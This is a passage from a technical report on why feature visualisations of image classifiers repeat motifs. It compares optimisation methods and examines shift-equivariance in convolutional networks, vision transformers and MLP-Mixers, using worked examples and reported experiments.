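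This report's first example, a row of eight pixels with the filter 1, 2, shows how this discourages copies. Suppose the reference photograph contains the motif 3, 1 once.

| Image | Sorted outputs | Mean squared difference from the reference |
|---|---|---|
| One copy | 6 5 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| One copy, shifted | 6 5 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 |
| Two copies, evenly spaced | 6 6 5 5 1 1 0 0 | 5.5 |

A second copy adds too many high activations, which worsens the match. Moving a single copy doesn't affect the match, because sorting discards the positions. The method therefore discourages copies without favouring the centre, but allows copies when the photographs contain them. For one neuron important for the pineapple class, the method produced groups of fruit, which Görgün and colleagues attribute to the many training photographs that show fruit in groups.

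In their comparison, the Fourier method and MACO gave highly repetitive images for a ResNet-50, and the new method gave much cleaner ones. Images from DeepInversion, an older method that matches each channel's mean and variance to values stored in the network, also repeated less. In another test of recognisability, CLIP, a model trained to match images with text, identified the right class for 66.6% of the new method's images, 12.9% of MACO's and 6.7% of the Fourier method's.

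In their comparison, Görgün and colleagues ran the Fourier method and MACO with small random crops, but used only jitter for their own method and DeepInversion. If crops encourage copies, some of the difference in repetition comes from the crops and not from matching the activations. Running all four methods with the same transformations would settle this.

Görgün and colleagues report that matching sorted lists loses local detail and can give an object an unrealistic structure, as in their image of a Persian cat. People also struggled to interpret the images of vacuum cleaners and ambulances, which tend to appear in complex scenes.

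Two methods from 2026 rely on image generators. Zhou, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability*, object to looking for a single best image at all. In a space with as many dimensions as an image has pixels, the most extreme point can be very unlike a typical one. They instead draw samples from a diffusion model and steer them towards images that activate the chosen feature, with probability proportional to

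$$p(x)\,e^{\beta s(x)},$$

where $p(x)$ is the model's probability for the image, $s(x)$ is the activation and $\beta$ sets the strength of the steering. If extra copies raise the activation, a maximiser will keep adding them as long as the regulariser permits, while this method also requires the image to be plausible. One would expect fewer copies, but Zhou and colleagues didn't measure repetition. Human raters gave their images an average of 2.92 for interpretability on a scale from 1 to 4, compared with 1.92 for MACO.

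Szokalski and Modrzejewski keep the optimisation but start it from a picture that Stable Diffusion produces while they amplify the chosen feature. They then run only 100 steps, so the result may depend heavily on that picture. They focus on noise and don't discuss copies.

### Does removing copies identify their cause?

The number of copies depends partly on the optimisation procedure. Nguyen and colleagues changed the optimiser while keeping the network's weights fixed, and the copies went away, so the weights alone can't determine how many appear. This result doesn't by itself show that the optimiser caused the copies.

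But restricting the optimiser can also remove copies that raise the objective. On a ring of eight pixels, with the filter 1, −1, no bias and an image norm of 1, the channel objective reaches its maximum of 2.83 with four pairs. If we let the optimiser change only the first two pixels, it ends with one pair and a score of 1.41. The restriction removed three pairs, but the unrestricted image had four because four pairs score higher than one.

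Centre-biased optimisation and centring should reduce the copies whether they come from the optimiser or from the network's shift symmetry. If the network treats all positions alike, a head can appear anywhere, so favouring the centre should help. Changes that favour no position are therefore more informative about which explanation is right.

| Change to the procedure | Favours the centre? | Reported effect |
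|---|---|---|
| Centre-biased optimisation | Yes | Far fewer copies |
| Centring | Yes | Content nearer the middle |
| Start from averaged photographs | Usually | Fewer copies |
| Jitter on a larger canvas | Slightly | Copies remained |
| Fourier parameterisation | No | Copies remained |
| Fixed magnitudes | No | Copies remained |
| Zoom | No | Object no longer split at the edges |
| Very strong smoothing | No | One blurry object |
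| Matching sorted activations | No | Less repetition |

Very strong smoothing and matching sorted activations reduced copies without favouring the centre of the image. This is evidence that a network's shift symmetry doesn't force an image to repeat. However, both methods also change the objective. A heavy smoothing penalty makes small objects score lower, and matching sorted activations replaces the objective entirely. The results therefore support the view that the objective causes the copies at least as much as the view that the optimiser does.

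Preconditioning changes only the path the optimiser takes to the maximum, and visualisations made with it still contained copies. Zooming also leaves the final objective unchanged and favours no position, so it would be useful to count copies with and without zooming.

Comparing the scores of images generated from the same network would also help. If an image with one lighthouse scores higher than an image with five, the optimiser got stuck at the image with five. If it scores lower, the objective favours the copies, and the centre-biased procedure works by keeping the optimiser away from higher-scoring images. Neither Nguyen and colleagues nor Ghiasi and colleagues report this comparison.

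Another test would be to take a finished image with a single object, lift all the restrictions and continue gradient ascent. New copies would show that the single object wasn't a maximum and that the restrictions had been preventing copies. The last phase of the centre-biased procedure lets patches come from anywhere, but its ten iterations are too few to tell. The fishing reel images, where the optimisation added fish to a photograph of one, are closer to this test and suggest that a good start doesn't remove the pressure to add copies. But according to Nguyen and colleagues, the optimiser completely redraws the main subject when it starts from a photograph, so the extra fish may have appeared before it had settled on a single one.

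## Networks with imperfect shift-equivariance or no convolutions

If repetition required exact shift-equivariance, repeated motifs should be rarer in networks that only approximate it and absent in networks that lack it. Strides, padding and fully connected layers all break shift-equivariance, and nearly every standard classifier has at least one of them, so existing visualisations already provide a rough test. The strength of this test depends on how far the networks depart from exact shift-equivariance, since a small departure might leave the images almost unchanged.

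### Strides

Strides can make different waves indistinguishable, an effect called aliasing. According to the sampling theorem, this happens only if the feature map contains waves with a period shorter than two sampling steps. In *Why do deep convolutional networks generalize so poorly to small image transformations?*, Azulay and Weiss (2018) prove that if every feature map is smooth enough, its sum over the sampled positions is exactly shift-invariant. They give the example of a detector that responds only when an object part is exactly at the centre of its receptive field. With stride 2, this detector finds the part only at even positions, so the sum depends on where the part is.

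In InceptionResNetV2, a deep ImageNet classifier, the strides multiply to about 60, so exact invariance can be expected for only one in 3,600 possible shifts. To measure the effect on predictions, Azulay and Weiss shrank 1,000 photographs, placed each on a black canvas and moved it by one pixel. A ResNet-50 from one software library changed its top prediction for 20% of the photographs, and a ResNet-50 from another library changed its top prediction for 29%. When they instead moved a cropping window over the original photograph, the figures were 6% and 14%.

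Zhang's remedy is to blur each feature map slightly before discarding values. Kayhan tested it on a ResNet-18 by comparing the network's predictions for two randomly shifted versions of the same image. The predictions agreed 86.4% of the time without the blur and 88.3% with it.

These are substantial departures from shift-invariance, but they need not discourage copies. On the ring of eight pixels, suppose that the filter 1, −1 has stride 2, followed by ReLU, and that the norm of the image is 1. The channel objective then gives these scores:

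| Image | Pixels | Score | Score after a shift of one pixel |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair | 0.71 −0.71 0 0 0 0 0 0 | 1.41 | 0 |
| Alternating | 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 0.35 −0.35 | 2.83 | 0 |

Shifting the image by one pixel removes the entire score, so invariance to one-pixel shifts fails completely. Among images of norm 1, an image with four pairs still scores twice as high as an image with one pair, and no image scores higher. The stride makes some positions useless, but four equally good ones remain, and the optimiser can put a copy of the pair in each.

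Görgün and colleagues published highly repetitive images from a ResNet-50, the architecture that often changed its predictions after one-pixel shifts of the input.

### Zero padding

Padding also breaks shift-equivariance, by marking where the image ends. If a filter's largest weight is off-centre, its strongest response falls a pixel or two to one side of the object. When the object is at the edge, that response can fall outside the output grid and disappear. Kayhan found that a network with a single 5 × 5 filter, zero padding and global max pooling classified patches as top left or bottom right with perfect accuracy.

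In a larger experiment, a four-layer network was trained to classify whether a red block was to the left or the right of a green one. In the training images, the blocks were always near the top when red was on the left and near the bottom when red was on the right. With zero padding, the network was 99.8% accurate on new images with the same arrangement but only 8.4% accurate when top and bottom were swapped, because it had learned the height of the blocks instead of their order. With wrap-around borders, the accuracy was 73.7% in both cases.

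The effect of the border spreads with every layer, so it can reach the middle of the image. When Kayhan surrounded the images with black borders of increasing width, a ResNet-18 trained to tell the two corners apart still succeeded with a border of 128 pixels. An effect that reaches 128 pixels would cover a whole 224-pixel image, where no pixel is more than 112 pixels from an edge.

Networks trained on ordinary photographs also contain information about position. Islam, Jia and Bruce (2020), in *How Much Position Information Do Convolutional Neural Networks Encode?*, froze a VGG16 and trained one small convolution on its activations to produce a map that brightens steadily from left to right. The correlation between the output and the correct map was 0.74 for photographs and 0.87 for plain white images, which contain no clues to position. The same convolution applied directly to photographs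 got 0.01. Most of the information was in the deeper layers, and removing VGG16's padding lowered the correlation from 0.74 to 0.38. Islam, Kowal and colleagues (2021), in *Position, Padding and Predictions*, conclude that networks without padding do not encode position.

However, information that a separate readout can recover may have little effect on a class score. In the experiment with coloured blocks, height predicted the class perfectly, so training favoured using it. Position says much less about the class of an ImageNet photograph. Even if a lighthouse at the edge contributes somewhat less to the class score than one in the middle, adding it can still raise the total.

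### Fully connected layers

Fully connected layers can depart from shift-equivariance more than other layers. Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune's images of repeated lighthouses came from a variant of AlexNet that ends in three fully connected layers, so repetition does not require exact shift-equivariance.

Lee, Yang and Wang (2020), in *What Does CNN Shift Invariance Look Like?*, measured how much an object's position affects the activations of AlexNet's fully connected layers. They cut 200 objects out of photographs and pasted each at every possible position on a white background. A linear classifier given the first fully connected layer's activations could tell with 99.9% accuracy whether an object was in the left or right half of the image. If the layer were exactly shift-invariant, the classifier could have done no better than chance (50%).

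The class scores in the last layer still allowed 98.4% accuracy, but varied much less with position. Lee and colleagues treated the 1,000 scores for an image as a vector and compared the vector for an object in the top left corner with the vectors for the same object elsewhere. The average cosine similarity was 0.92, compared with 0.83 for the first fully connected layer. AlexNet's class scores are therefore roughly shift-invariant, although its fully connected layers don't guarantee this.

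ResNet-50 did about as well, with a similarity of 0.95 and a left–right accuracy of 99.2%. It averages over all positions before its only fully connected layer, so the remaining information about position must come from earlier in the network, presumably from padding and strides. Zhang's blurring removed a fine grid pattern from the similarities but hardly changed the results for large shifts.

In another experiment, which bears more directly on copies, Lee and colleagues recorded AlexNet's activations for images with strawberries in different places, added the activations, and used a trained image generator to turn the total back into a picture. For the first fully connected layer, the picture consistently showed strawberries in all the expected places. Even in this layer, which has separate weights for every position, the activations for several objects seem to be close to the sum of the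 activations for each one, and this kind of independence lets extra copies raise a score.

The last layer kept less information about the number of strawberries. A reconstruction of an ordinary image of three strawberries from its class scores, with nothing added, contained at least four. Spoonbills multiplied similarly in Mahendran and Vedaldi's inversions. The generator could have added the extra fruit, though, because class scores leave much of the image unspecified.

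### Shift-invariance learned from data

A network can learn properties from its training images that its architecture doesn't guarantee. In *Quantifying Translation-Invariance in Convolutional Neural Networks* (2018), Kauderer-Abrams trained small convolutional networks on handwritten digits, with a fully connected layer near the end. Some were trained only on centred digits, and others on digits shifted at random by up to ten pixels. Shifting the digits is a form of data augmentation, which means adding altered copies of the training images. Both training sets contained 50,000 images, so the augmented set had fewer distinct digits.

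To measure invariance, Kauderer-Abrams shifted a test digit and divided the change in the network's output by the typical distance between the outputs for different digits. A value of 0 means perfect invariance, and a value of 1 means that the shift changed the output as much as switching to a different digit typically would. Every network trained with shifted digits was more invariant than every network trained without them. A network with one convolutional layer and no pooling, trained on shifted digits, was more invariant than one with two convolutional and two pooling layers trained only on centred digits. The number of pooling layers and the size of the filters had much smaller effects.

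Learned invariance can extend to unfamiliar objects. In *Convolutional Neural Networks Are Not Invariant to Translation*, Biscione and Bowers (2021) trained networks to recognise small objects at one position on a black canvas, then tested them on the same objects everywhere else. AlexNet and VGG16 performed at chance if they started from random weights, but much better if they had first trained on ImageNet, although the clothes, handwritten characters and rendered 3D objects in the tests look little like ImageNet photographs. Biscione and Bowers suspect that random cropping during ImageNet training is responsible, because it shows the network similar objects in many places.

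Networks could also lose the invariance. Some had learned to recognise 3D objects at every position, with at least 95% accuracy in almost all cases. After further training with the objects in one place, their accuracy fell to about 80%.

Azulay and Weiss conclude, less favourably, that augmentation makes a network invariant only for images very similar to typical training images, which an optimised image full of lighthouses is not. But they counted changes in the top prediction after one-pixel shifts, while Biscione and Bowers tested whether a network still recognises an object after a large shift. A network can fail the first test often and still do well on the second. The second test is more relevant to repetition, because the question is whether the network still recognises a lighthouse far from the first one.

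Learned shift-invariance would explain how AlexNet's images can contain copies of a motif despite its fully connected layers. It also makes AlexNet a weaker test of the architectural explanation than it appears, because AlexNet is roughly shift-invariant and rough shift-invariance might still be necessary for repetition.

### What transformers and mixers share with convolutional networks

Vision transformers look like a better control, because their only convolution is the first step, which converts each patch into a list of numbers. A standard one has 768 filters and divides a 224-pixel image into 196 patches, each 16 pixels wide. As Nguyen, Vuong and colleagues (2022), in *Vision Transformer Visualization*, describe, it then adds a position encoding, a further list of numbers that is different for each patch. For patch $x_i$ and filter $f_j$, the result is

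$$z[i,j] = \langle f_j, x_i\rangle + E[i,j],$$

where $E$ is the position encoding.

The later layers share their weights across patches too, so without $E$, reordering the patches in any way would reorder the outputs in the same way. A convolutional layer has the corresponding property only for shifts. So for movements by whole patches, a transformer without position encodings has more symmetry than a convolutional network. The encodings break this symmetry to a degree determined by training.

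The first step alone is enough to favour repetition. Consider the channel objective for $z$, with the norm of the image fixed at 1. The position encoding adds a constant to the total and therefore has no effect on which image is best. The patches don't overlap, so the rest of the objective is the sum of $\langle f_j, x_i\rangle$ over 196 separate patches. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, it is highest when every patch is the same multiple of $f_j$:

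$$x_i = \frac{f_j}{14\,\|f_j\|}, \qquad \sum_i \langle f_j, x_i\rangle = 14\,\|f_j\| .$$

A single copy of the motif with all the contrast would score $\|f_j\|$. The unique best image is therefore a perfect tiling of 196 copies of one small motif, whatever the filter has learned. The motif is only 16 pixels wide, so this result has little to do with heads or lighthouses. Jitter would also remove the tiling, because the gradient averaged over all positions of the patch grid is the same at every pixel, which leaves a flat colour.

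MLP-Mixer and ResMLP are classifiers built from fully connected layers. *Plug-In Inversion* explains that they start with the same kind of patch filters as vision transformers, then alternate between layers that combine the channels within each patch and layers that combine patches using weights that depend on their positions. These networks therefore break shift-equivariance repeatedly, which makes them a somewhat better control than transformers, but the layers that combine channels still share weights across positions.

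Ghiasi, Kazemi and colleagues found in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) that a trained transformer behaves more like a convolutional network than its design requires. Any patch can influence any other from the first layer onwards, yet each patch's activations usually still reflect its own part of the image. In a photograph of a lizard on a gravel road, for example, one feature was active on nearly all the gravel patches but not on the lizard.

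The last layer was an exception. A transformer normally predicts the class from the class token, an extra list of numbers that does not belong to any patch. When Ghiasi and colleagues applied the same final classifier to the output of a single patch instead, it was 75.8% accurate on average, compared with 84.2% for the class token. They conclude that the last layer has learned to do something like average pooling. If so, a class objective in a transformer adds up evidence from many positions, much as it does in a convolutional network with global pooling.

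### Visualisations of transformers and mixers

*Plug-In Inversion* shows class images for convolutional networks, transformers and mixers, all made with the same settings. These settings include centring and zoom, which keep the content near the middle and leave little room for a second object. So if a transformer's images show a single volcano, the procedure could be the reason.

For comparison, Ghiasi and colleagues also used a DeepDream-style procedure with neither restriction to make an image of every ImageNet class from one transformer and one ResMLP. Other networks classified the ResMLP's images with an average accuracy of 51.3%, about the same as the 49.2% for the restricted procedure, so many of the unrestricted images must contain recognisable features. Counting the objects in them would directly test whether copies appear in a network with position-dependent weights.

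The procedure in *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* is much less restrictive. The optimisation starts from noise and maximises the sum of one feature over all patches (the channel objective). It uses jitter, total variation, random colour changes and added noise, but no centring or zoom. Ghiasi and colleagues visualised 38 models this way and describe a progression from textures in the early layers to parts and whole objects in the later ones, as in convolutional networks. They studied what the features respond to and did not measure how often a motif occurs.

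Repetition can be what a feature detects. Ghiasi and colleagues visualised one feature of a CLIP transformer and got an image of a crowd of people. The photographs that activated the feature most also showed many copies of something, but not always people. The researchers suggest that it responds to many similar objects, which would be useful for matching images with captions. In this case the copies are neither an artefact of the optimiser nor a consequence of weight sharing.

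They also report that transformers consistently produce better backgrounds than convolutional networks. This could affect the number of copies, because if grass and snow raise the score for a class, the optimiser can fill the space around an animal with scenery instead of another animal. Transformers do seem to get more information from backgrounds. With the main object masked, the transformer ViT-B16 had the correct class among its top five predictions for 31.6% of photographs, compared with 18.7% for a ResNet-50. However, the masks were rectangles, and the transformer was also ahead when only the object was visible.

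Zhu and Cangelosi made the most direct comparison, using the same procedure, without centring, on three convolutional networks and ViT-B/16. All four produced red and black spots for the ladybird class. MobileNet's images contained clusters of whole ladybirds, while the transformer's were diffuse and had no clear boundaries between objects. At first glance, this is what we would expect if copies fade without convolutions.

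There are good reasons to doubt that reading. Even among the convolutional networks, InceptionV3 produced more coherent images than MobileNet. The transformer also has about twenty times as many weights as MobileNet. The diffuse images might also reflect failed optimisation, since Zhu and Cangelosi used a Fourier method without MACO's fixed magnitudes.

Visualisations of the transformer's first two layers showed periodic dots, lines and stripes that resembled woven fabric. Simple textures can therefore repeat in a network whose only convolution is the initial patch filter. The tiling derived above probably doesn't fully explain the repetition, because random shifts during the optimisation would weaken any pattern locked to the patch grid.

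Zhu and Cangelosi also made adversarial perturbations for photographs of a ladybird, a butterfly and a pineapple. The transformer's perturbations had a visible grid pattern that was weaker or absent in ResNet50V2's, and Zhu and Cangelosi suggest that the patches may be the cause. The transformer's perturbations could also be five times as strong, which may have made the grid easier to see. If a feature visualisation had a grid with the same spacing as the patches, it would be similar to the checkerboards that strides produce and would do little to explain repeated objects.

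### More selective controls

Transformers and mixers differ from convolutional networks in too many ways to isolate the effect of shift-equivariance. A locally connected classifier trained on ImageNet would be a better comparison. Ortega Caro and colleagues trained locally connected networks on small photographs but made no feature visualisations. One would need to train a matched pair of networks, one convolutional and one locally connected, on randomly shifted photographs until they were about equally shift-invariant in the test of Lee and colleagues. One could then make class images for both and count the objects in them. If the locally connected network still produced fewer copies, learned invariance could not explain the difference.

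Transformers allow a similar comparison if the same model is trained with and without position encodings. Without them, a transformer whose class score averages over all patches is exactly invariant to any rearrangement of whole patches, so the comparison would change the symmetry but keep the patch filters and the number of layers the same. The model without encodings might also learn different features because it couldn't tell how the patches fit together, so the change in symmetry might not be the only cause of a difference in the number of copies.

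An untrained convolutional network has weight sharing but no learned features, so any repetition in its images would have to come from the architecture, the objective or the optimiser. The results for linear layers suggest that stripes and simple textures could appear even with random filters. Lighthouses could not appear, because the network would not have learned to distinguish them from other patterns.
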